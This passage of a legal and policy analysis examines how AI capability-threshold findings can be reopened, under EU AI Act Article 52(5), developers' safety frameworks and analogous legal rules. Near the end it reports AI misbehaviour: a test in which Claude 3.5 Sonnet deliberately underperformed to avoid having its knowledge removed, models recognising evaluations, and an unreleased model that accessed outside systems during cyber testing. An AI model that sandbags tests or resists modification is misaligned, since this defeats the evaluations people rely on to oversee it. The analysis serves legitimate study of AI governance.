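The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the provider has owed the duties since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider, so even a provider whose arguments are correct must comply until then.

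An acceptance is easy to reopen. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and the guidelines set no time limit.

Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines contain a matching rule for a rejection. Suppose a provider notifies the Commission before training, forecasting a model slightly weaker than the best, and the Commission rejects its arguments. The finished model then turns out much weaker than forecast. The provider now has far better evidence, but Article 52 allows it to present its arguments only "with its notification". It also can't ask for a reassessment, because Article 52(5) covers only ordinary designations under Article 52(4). A provider that finds an error in the benchmark behind its rejected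 arguments is in the same position.

This gap probably matters more than any difficulty in the wording of Article 52(5), since most of the largest models presumably enter the category through the presumption. A provider that merely overcounted its training compute is better off, because the presumption never applied if the true figure was below 10²⁵.

The difference between acceptance and rejection is partly defensible, because the Commission depends on information from the provider and needs a way to respond if that information was wrong. But the scheme then provides a procedure only for errors that made a model look safe, not dangerous. The US nuclear regulator's exception for "exceptionally grave" issues similarly favors evidence of danger.

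### Article 52(5), clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 52* reproduces the text in force since July 2026. Under Article 52(5), only "a provider whose model has been designated" may make a reasoned request for reassessment, so a business that has built its products on the model cannot make one.

The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". "Objective" and "detailed" presumably rule out bare assertion. An earlier draft, still available on Algolia's *Article 52b*, had "concrete" instead of "detailed" but already limited the reasons to those that had arisen since the decision.

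The article has no explicit diligence test, so a provider need not explain why it didn't raise a point sooner. If the reasons must have arisen after the decision, the article hardly needs such a test, for the reason Geiß gave about later events in ICJ cases.

A provider can first request reassessment six months after the designation. If the Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. But if the Commission declines to reassess, the wording does not stop the provider from asking again the next week.

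The wording also measures newness from the original designation, not the latest request, so a literal reading would let a provider submit the same reasons every six months. When the Surface Transportation Board faced this problem with the Village of Barrington, it compared late evidence with the most recent record. The Commission would probably do the same.

The Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess", so it must consider the request but need not reopen the designation. The article sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. A provider could probably insist on reasons for a refusal, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions.

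If the Commission reassesses, it asks whether the model "can still be considered to present systemic risks" under Annex XIII. The article does not specify how much the new reasons must matter. But because Annex XIII has several criteria, a provider may, like Tunisia, have difficulty showing that one factor was decisive. A model that the Commission designated for both its benchmark results and its number of users might keep the designation even if the benchmark results proved worthless.

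Article 52 sets no deadline for requesting a reassessment, so a provider could ask for one ten years later. This is of little use to companies if they replace their models every year or so. The six-month wait affects them more, because it may cover much of the time in which a model is commercially valuable. The duties apply during the wait, and Article 52 does not suspend them while a request is pending.

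A waiting period does make sense for one kind of request, in which the provider argues that newer models have overtaken its own. Because "high-impact capabilities" are defined relative to the most advanced models, the European Commission expects the required level to rise over time. A model that ranked with the best in March could be unremarkable a year later without having changed. That would be a reason that had arisen since the designation, and the provider could hardly have shown it in the first few weeks.

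A provider might also retrain the model so that it loses a dangerous ability. The guidelines treat everything the provider does to a model after its main training run as development of the same model, so the designation would still apply to the retrained version. It is less certain whether retraining would count as a reason to lift the designation. The Commission might call it another safeguard, like the filter, though losing an ability is different from refusing to use it.

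### When the error is older than the designation

Suppose the Commission designates a model on 1 March. The model's training used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, but it matched the best models on a biology benchmark. In June the benchmark's makers discover that the answer key was faulty, and the model's corrected score is far below the leaders' scores. On 1 September, once the six-month waiting period has passed, the provider asks for a reassessment.

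The ICJ admits only facts that existed when it gave its judgment, so the faulty key would meet that requirement. Article 52(5) instead appears to require reasons that arose after the designation decision.

On a strict reading, the request fails because the key was already wrong on 1 March and neither the model nor the test has changed since. The word "still" suggests that the designation was right when the Commission made it, and under the guidelines the provider's task is to show that its model "no longer" presents systemic risks. A provider that thinks the Commission made a mistake should challenge the designation in court within the time limit, much as the US Supreme Court required in Locomotive Engineers.

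Other EU rules give this reading limited support, because they list incorrect information as a separate ground for reopening a case. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 EU law that amended the Act, lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, accept binding commitments from a company under investigation. The AI Office can reopen the case if the facts change or if the company's information was incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The implementing regulation on fines similarly allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings after incorrect information or a significant change in a model's risks. Legislators who wanted Article 52(5) to cover errors could have written it the same way. But both texts came two years after Article 52 and mainly protect the authority against being misled, so they are weak evidence of what the legislators meant in 2024.

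On a broader reading, the request is admissible. Article 52(5) refers to reasons, whereas the ICJ's rule refers to a fact. Nobody could have offered the faulty key as a reason before June, because nobody knew about it. The Commission must ask whether the model can still be *considered* to present systemic risks. That depends on what the evidence now supports, and a score known to be wrong is not evidence of such risks. The strict reading also has the odd result that a model that never belonged in the category must wait for better models to appear before it can leave, just like a model that was once among the most capable.

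On the broader reading, "arisen since" would still exclude whatever the provider knew, or had in its files, on 1 March. The phrase would therefore have an effect even though a provider can always think of another argument after a decision. It would work as a diligence test, which a provider that relied on somebody else's benchmark should pass.

The broader reading seems better to me because the usual reasons for finality are as weak here as they are for scientific papers, and extra duties on a harmless model do not make the public safer. The Commission's discretion to refuse and the six-month wait already protect it from endless requests. Still, the strict reading is closer to the Commission's guidelines, though these do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

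Besides making the argument about wording, a careful provider would test the model again after the designation, with a corrected answer key or a different benchmark, and present the new result. A strict reader could still object that the model's ability had not changed. But Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider benchmarks and evaluations, so a new evaluation would add to the material it must weigh and would be harder to dismiss as an old reason.

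### Annulment and its deadline

A provider ordinarily challenges a designation by asking the EU's General Court to annul it. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the provider has two months from the day the Commission notifies it of the decision, and the court's procedural rules add ten days for distance. In the example, the deadline would fall around 11 May, a few weeks before anyone discovered the faulty key.

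The provider therefore has no formal way to raise the error from its discovery in June until September, and on the strict reading it has none afterwards. A longer deadline for annulment might not help much, because the EU courts generally judge a decision's lawfulness on the information available to the institution when it acted, and in March the Commission had no reason to doubt the key.

Challenging the designation in court does not suspend it, although the judges can order a suspension. If the Commission refused to reassess, the provider could try to challenge the refusal, but would find it hard to win because Article 52(5) provides only that the Commission "may" reassess. In other fields, the EU courts accept that substantial new facts can justify a request to re-examine a final decision. That principle might cover an error that nobody could have known about, but it is uncertain how it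 would fit with that article's specific procedure.

The Commission could also correct its own mistake. Article 52(5) limits what a provider may request, much as section 307 of the Clean Air Act limits petitioners and not the EPA. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which would make little sense if it could never remove a model. Nothing in Article 52 requires the Commission to wait six months before acting on its own initiative, so it could lift a mistaken designation within days, although the provider cannot force it to.

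Article 51(3) lets the Commission raise the compute threshold to reflect technical progress, which would release models from the presumption without a finding that their original classification was wrong. The Commission can also add new benchmarks and indicators to the test.

### Changes and practice up to December 2026

None of the recent legal changes closes the gap for errors. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. It amended Articles 50 and 56 but nothing between them, so Articles 51 and 52 are unchanged. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets those two articles but cannot change them.

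The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine. A company facing a fine can see the file and gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The regulation does not extend these rights to a provider that seeks a reassessment, though the general rights in the Charter would presumably still apply.

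The Commission can demand the same access to a model that the provider's employees have, including its weights, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Such evaluations would be a good way to check a disputed designation, but the AI Act does not link them to reassessment.

The Commission has also put off further work on the designation criteria. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document from the start of the year listed them as low priority. By then, the Commission's research service had already coordinated expert reports on when models pose systemic risk (Joint Research Centre, 2025). Without a more detailed method, a provider will find it harder to show that its designation depended on one faulty score.

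There seems to be no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model under Article 52, and so none of it reassessing a designation. Its FAQ and its page on Article 52 explain the procedure without naming any designated model. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on large online services. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox on the same day.

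Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified incidents at AI laboratories as the first test of the rules. The early disputes seem to be about what companies do with their models. Disputes about classification may stay rare while the presumption covers the largest models automatically. If the Commission has designated no model so far, the six-month wait means no provider can request a reassessment before June 2027.

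## Threshold findings made by AI developers

AI developers have made most threshold findings so far, under their own safety policies. The developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, makes the finding and would also decide whether to withdraw it, whereas under the EU's rules a company that wants a designation lifted has to persuade the European Commission. Developers seldom need to withdraw a finding, because they can usually continue developing or deploying the model once their safeguards are strong enough. That may explain why Anthropic's policy, which describes other procedures in detail, has none for reversing a finding.

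### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed its thresholds. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, see it afterwards. Their approval is necessary only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create.

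In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying in advance which tests would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. It now relies on an overall argument, which makes a finding harder to correct later. In the hypothetical virus test, a score of 76 is below the cutoff of 80, so the finding is overturned. When a finding rests on test scores, expert opinion and staff surveys weighed together, a company can correct one of them and still keep its conclusion in good faith, as the ICJ did with Tunisia.

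The closest thing to a rule on reopening is a duty to review certain deployment decisions. When Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision looks reasonable in light of "any noteworthy new information". The duty has no deadline or diligence test, but it doesn't cover findings about thresholds. Still, the policy doesn't stop the two decision-makers from reaching the opposite conclusion in a later report.

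Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company lowered this threshold to a "checkpoint" that leads only to more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities, at that level, called for the stricter standard. Between April and July 2026, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once and its threshold for automated research twice. These are changes of policy, not corrections to findings about a model. The policy's change log contains no case of a model being moved to a lower safeguard standard because the evidence about it was wrong, though a log of policy changes would not necessarily include one.

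OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The group can recommend further evaluation, which could presumably include a retest, but its review is meant to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

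Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning" tests followed by a broader assessment of the model. In April 2026, the company added lower levels that it tracks. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a third-party summary, reports that a corporate governance body must approve the safety argument before general release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, welcomes the lower levels but criticises the governance section as thin and reliant on internal judgment.

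The early-warning stage makes false positives easier to correct. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert level for one type of cyberattack ability, but not the Critical Capability Level. Google responded by testing more often. If the alert had been false, Google could have let it lapse without reversing a finding, much as a journal can lift an expression of concern.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

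When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4. It had not determined that Opus 4 had the ability, and it called the step precautionary and provisional.

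In one test, people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use the model without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. But each group had only eight to ten people, and both scores had a margin of 13 points either way. Within those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). This result justifies caution but does not settle how much the model helps.

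Anthropic's May 2025 statement about Opus 4, "we cannot rule it out", was about the evidence, so it is hard to say what would show that the company was wrong. If a trial with 500 people had found a year later that Opus 4 gave no help at all, the statement would still have been true, even though the model had been harmless all along. To show that the statement itself was mistaken, someone would have to find a fault in the evidence the company already had, such as a marking error that raised the scores of the people using Opus 4. The safeguards would have been unnecessary in either case.

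The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force that month, required the company to conduct a follow-up assessment of Opus 4 while it upgraded the model's safeguards, "to confirm that further safeguards are not necessary". The assessment was meant to determine whether the model needed even more protection, not whether it needed less.

Anthropic has since made the provisional step permanent, and the July 2026 version of its policy commits it to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for this kind of risk. Whether Opus 4 itself crossed the threshold mattered little once the company had far more capable models. If it had not, the unnecessary precaution would have done fairly little harm. Anthropic had to run filters, and some biologists probably had harmless questions blocked, but the release went ahead.

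### GPT-6 Astra and the head start

OpenAI's finding about Astra also began with a failure to rule out a capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. By 18 August it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during cyber testing, and that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI later rated the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

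Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On the first, the outside evidence is mixed. The security company Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, where its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. That is a large improvement, but it falls short of "every severity" in "many" systems. (Both models did better on the hard challenges than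 on the medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable scale of difficulty.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested something closer to the second. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the simulated company network, Zero Energy, had been through a security review and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest break-in at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

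Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results. If GPT-6.2 Astra's real chance of success on each attempt were 75%, it would succeed on all 12 only about 3% of the time. A challenge to the test would have to target AISI's setup. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

The missing safeguards don't affect the threshold finding, because the threshold concerns what the model can do. The European Commission takes the same view of filters. The missing defenders matter somewhat more, since a company with nobody watching its network is not fully a well-defended target.

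The models' extra access is the most serious problem because it could have spared them the hardest part of the attack. Repeating the runs without it would test this. If GPT-6 Astra then failed, the test would no longer support its Critical rating. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, its failure shows that the access alone was not enough to succeed, though it might still have been necessary. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating for both newer models.

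The setup error would be a weak ground for reopening under most of the rules described so far. AISI disclosed it along with the results, so readers who relied on the test knew about it or could have known, whereas a failed rerun would be new evidence.

Even a failed rerun of AISI's test would not undo OpenAI's finding, though. The finding never depended on that test, which AISI published almost four months after OpenAI's first announcement. As with El Salvador's riverbed, discrediting this evidence would leave the original ground in place, in this case OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI holds those evaluations, so an error in them would probably come to light only if OpenAI or someone it had given access found it.

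The finding has not kept the models off the market, and GPT-6.2 Astra is available to the public with its safeguards on. But others are already acting on the results. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. A company that has paid for new defences would be unlikely to want its money back if AISI's rerun failed, so its reliance on the finding is weaker than that of a railway that bought a line on fixed terms.

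### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic considers its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the "effective scale" of models (computing power times efficiency) by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Anthropic compares the pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

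Anthropic's threshold is met if the company can "observe or expect" the doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the company relied on expectation. In early November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, an amended prospectus warned that the company might soon meet the threshold. A further amendment on 10 November announced that it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, reported with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements can both be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the research is heading.

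A good reason to allow a finding based on expectation is that benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the faster research has already happened. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards.

METR, which evaluates AI models, had just studied the same question unusually closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's staff were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included every developer's models, the figure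 was 1.4. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain.

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published in August. In the public report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's own numbers that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they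 had not. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's other report, on the company's pace up to October, and thought in November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed by then.

Even researchers who had seen Anthropic's internal data were therefore unsure whether the company had crossed the threshold in July. Correcting a number would not have settled the question, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold also requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. The definition was also changing. In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making it much faster than it would otherwise have been. It conceded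 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would itself speed it up. But the redacted material included forecasts for future models, which are the kind of evidence the finding rests on.

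The same difficulty arose a few months earlier, when Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. Claude Mythos Preview had shown a sudden jump in ability, which the company attributed to human researchers after interviewing them. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the jump, quotes Anthropic's admission that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

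The part of the November finding based on expectation is a forecast, so only later events can show whether it was wrong, as with the trains through Barrington. The Surface Transportation Board, however, had predicted a specific number, 20.3 trains a day in 2015. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify in its filing which future models it had in mind, how large the acceleration would be or when it would happen. If progress in 2027 turned out to be only 1.3 times as fast as before, Anthropic could answer that the doubling was still to come, or that its own safeguards had slowed the work. Even a forecast that proves wrong may have been reasonable when it was made.

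Evidence about the past might weaken the finding more. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all companies' models: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened. That would be a newly discovered fact in the strict sense, and rerunning the benchmarks on old models could establish it. It would weaken the claim about the overall rate of progress, though Anthropic could still rely on its forecasts.

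Anthropic's policy provides for outside scrutiny after this finding. A model that crosses the threshold is considered "highly capable", and if Anthropic heavily redacts a Risk Report on such a model, it must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. The reviewer may publish any disagreement but cannot overturn the finding. At least 200 employees also see the full report and are probably best placed to notice a mistake.

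Outside review has so far pushed towards higher classifications. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its research threshold at the time. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report from that month and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had a small sample and vaguely graded questions. Outsiders have had little reason to argue that one of Anthropic's models is less capable than the company believes.

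A mistaken finding would also burden Anthropic less than it would have under its original policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated its strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry and will not promise to follow them alone. Meeting the research threshold now leads mainly to closer logging of internal AI work, ambitious security research and the external review. Anthropic has promised to delay development only if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all competitors with comparable models have strong safeguards and it has not yet matched them.

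### Why test results are hard to correct

It is easier for a test to show that a model can do something than that it can't. If GPT-6 Astra breaks into a network once without help, it can break into that network, but if it fails ten times, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. So a lower score on a retest does not by itself show that an earlier threshold finding was a false positive. A reason to think that the earlier success was not genuine is better evidence.

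The two best-documented reasons are leaked questions, whose effect Xiao and Cheng measured, and faulty answer keys like those in FrontierMath. Zero Energy avoids both problems because it was new, so no model could have trained on accounts of it, and it needs no answer key, since the model either takes over the network or doesn't. But a setup mistake can distort results just as a wrong key can, and future models can train on the paper AISI has published about it.

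Scores also depend on how many tokens testers let a model use, tokens being the units of text it reads and writes. AISI's earlier simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps to take over. AISI plotted each model's progress against the number of tokens it used, up to 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In a paper on its ranges published earlier in 2026, AISI reported that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

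If a developer finds that a model exceeds a threshold with a budget of 100 million tokens and then retests it with 10 million, an accurate but lower score on the retest is not evidence that the first finding was wrong. The relevant budget is what a real attacker would spend. Cost would hardly constrain an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168.

Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. With so few attempts, that result alone can't establish that the newer version is better. If two equally good models win nine times between them in ten attempts each, their totals will differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer version probably was better, because it also solved an industrial control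 network that no earlier model had solved.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans 0.92. A model that recognises a test may not cheat on it, but a late-2024 experiment by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, shows how it could. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of multiplication questions right when it had reason to do well, but 34% when it had read that a high score would lead the developers to remove its knowledge of arithmetic.

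Newer models may be less inclined to underperform deliberately on tests, or better at hiding it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation the possibility that models are aware of being tested more often than the company believes. A model can pretend to be weaker than it is but not stronger, so this mostly biases threshold findings toward understating capability. A developer that presents a weak retest as proof that an earlier finding was a false positive therefore has to show that the model was trying.

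These problems get worse as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure. A test that a model passes every time cannot show how far above the threshold the model is, so it cannot show whether a modest correction would bring the model back below.

Finally, a developer can produce new evidence whenever it likes. El Salvador needed a geological study and field work in a river delta, and Malaysia needed another country's archives, but a developer can rerun a test in an afternoon and choose the tools, the budget and the version of the questions. It can also look for errors only in tests with unfavorable results, a smaller version of the weakness in the physicists' audit of answer keys.

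Suppose a developer has correctly found that a model is over a threshold, but chance puts the model's score below the threshold in one run out of ten. If the developer runs the test once more, it has a 10% chance of getting a score that seems to clear the model. If it runs the test ten more times, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. All ten results together would show that the finding was probably right, but often only the developer knows how many times it ran the test.

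## One disputed AI finding under each rule

A developer that can rerun its own tests in an afternoon will often have new evidence to show a regulator. The rule largely determines whether the regulator must consider that evidence and whether the evidence can undo a halt. A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ.

### The halt and three requests to lift it

Suppose a regulator tests a model on 200 multiple-choice questions about handling dangerous pathogens. An outside laboratory wrote the questions and keeps the answer key secret so that the answers can't leak into training data. A score of 50% or more triggers a halt to all work on the model. The model answers 124 questions correctly, or 62%. On 1 February, after a public comment period and a hearing, the regulator finds that the model has crossed the threshold and orders the halt. Nobody appeals in time.

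Four months later, on 1 June, the developer asks the regulator to withdraw the finding, for one of three reasons.

- In variant A, the answer key is faulty. The laboratory took 40 answers from an outdated manual that was also in the model's training data. On 33 of them the model gave the manual's wrong answer and gained a point, on three it gave the right answer and lost one, and on four it was wrong either way. The corrected total is 124 − 33 + 3 = 94, or 47%.
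- In variant B, nobody has found a fault in the test. The developer has run its own study, with 200 new questions that the model answers in its own words and virologists mark. The model scores 45%.
- In variant C, the test was right. The developer has since retrained the model, which now scores 24%, about what guessing would earn on questions with four options.

Of the six rules, only Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act concerns AI models. To apply the other five, this section puts the regulator in the place of the court, agency or journal editor. A systemic-risk designation under Article 52(5) doesn't halt anything, but this section assumes that it does.

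### Variant A: a faulty answer key

The faulty key should be the easiest problem to deal with, because anyone with the key and a current manual can check the correction. It is the easiest under COPE's guidelines for journals. The corrected score reverses the conclusion, so the editor would retract, and the developer has no deadline or diligence test to meet.

Article 61 of the ICJ's Statute leads to the same result, but the developer has more to prove. The wrong answers were already in the key on 1 February, so they count as a newly discovered fact, and they are decisive because the finding rested on the score alone. The developer was not negligent in missing them, because the laboratory kept the key secret. It has six months from 1 June to apply. If the regulator had put the whole key on the hearing record, the developer would be much closer to Tunisia's position, because the ICJ treats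 judges and parties as knowing whatever the material in the case establishes. The regulator could then argue that any virologist who read the key would have seen the mistakes.

The margin of error on a 200-question test is about seven points either way, so a model that scored 47% could still have a true ability above 50%. A regulator reluctant to lift the halt might raise this objection, but it is a weak defence of the finding. The regulator had defined its threshold as a score, and a score of 47% on 1 February would not have led to a halt.

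The US railway board would probably reopen too, since it accepts petitions at any time and the corrected score changes the result. A faulty key is both a "material error" and "new evidence", but the developer should make sure its petition claims new evidence, because under Locomotive Engineers a court will not review the Board's refusal if the petition claims only error. The general rule on petitions, reproduced by FindLaw, also requires a party to explain why it did not offer its evidence before, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) applies that requirement to late petitions. The developer has a good explanation, since the key was secret.

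The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a set of changes proposed in March, would give parties ten days after an event to file most motions that arise from it. Under this rule, the developer would have until 11 June to file, with sworn statements from experts about the wrong answers. The proposal would also allow a party to seek reconsideration of a "clear and material error", but only within seven days of the decision.

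The motion must also address a significant safety issue. Read literally, this includes whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, whichever way the answer goes. But the NRC describes its reopening test as a way to ensure that late arguments raise "critical issues", and it might not consider a false alarm critical. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the commission finalised its new hearing rules in October and that they apply to hearings that open after they take effect.

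The Clean Air Act's 60-day limit would not apply here because it covers only grounds that arose after the comment period. If the regulator published its finding on 1 February, that limit would expire on 2 April. The wrong answers were already in the answer key during the comment period, but the public could not practicably point them out because the key was secret.

Petitions on this basis sometimes succeed. The D.C. Circuit (2020) granted one about hazardous emissions from power plants during boiler startup, because the petitioners could not practicably have raised their two objections earlier and both were of central relevance. It sent the rule back to the EPA without deciding whether the rule was sound. The D.C. Circuit (2011) also overturned a refusal to reconsider limits on cement makers.

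But the developer might wait a long time. In 2012 the EPA limited hazardous emissions from factories that make PVC, a common plastic, and the manufacturers argued that some of the limits rested on faulty data. They had raised many of these objections for the first time in petitions for reconsideration, which the EPA had not yet answered. In an opinion on FindLaw, the court held that it could not review those objections until the agency had dealt with them. A company can keep operating under a disputed emission limit, at some cost, but a halted developer can't keep working on its model. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency or a court could suspend the halt for at most three months.

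Article 52(5) is the least helpful of the six rules for this variant. The developer cannot ask for a reassessment until 1 August, two months after the discovery. Even then, its request succeeds only if "arisen since" is read more broadly, so that the discovery counts as a new reason.

### Variant B: a second study

Because of the developer's study, the regulator must decide which of two tests to believe. With 200 questions in each, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 17 points less than one time in a thousand, so the two tests are probably measuring somewhat different abilities. If the regulator gives them equal weight, the average is 53.5% and the model stays above the 50% threshold. The regulator would have to put more than 70% of the weight on the developer's study to bring the average below it. The study will therefore have trouble meeting any rule that requires new evidence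 to be decisive.

Under Article 61 it would probably fail earlier, on diligence, because the developer had the model in January and could have run the study then. El Salvador attributed its late evidence about the river to the state of the science and a civil war. The developer would have a similar excuse if its method had not been invented by February. It would then face the question that the ICJ left open in El Salvador's case, whether a new study is a new fact or only new evidence of an old one.

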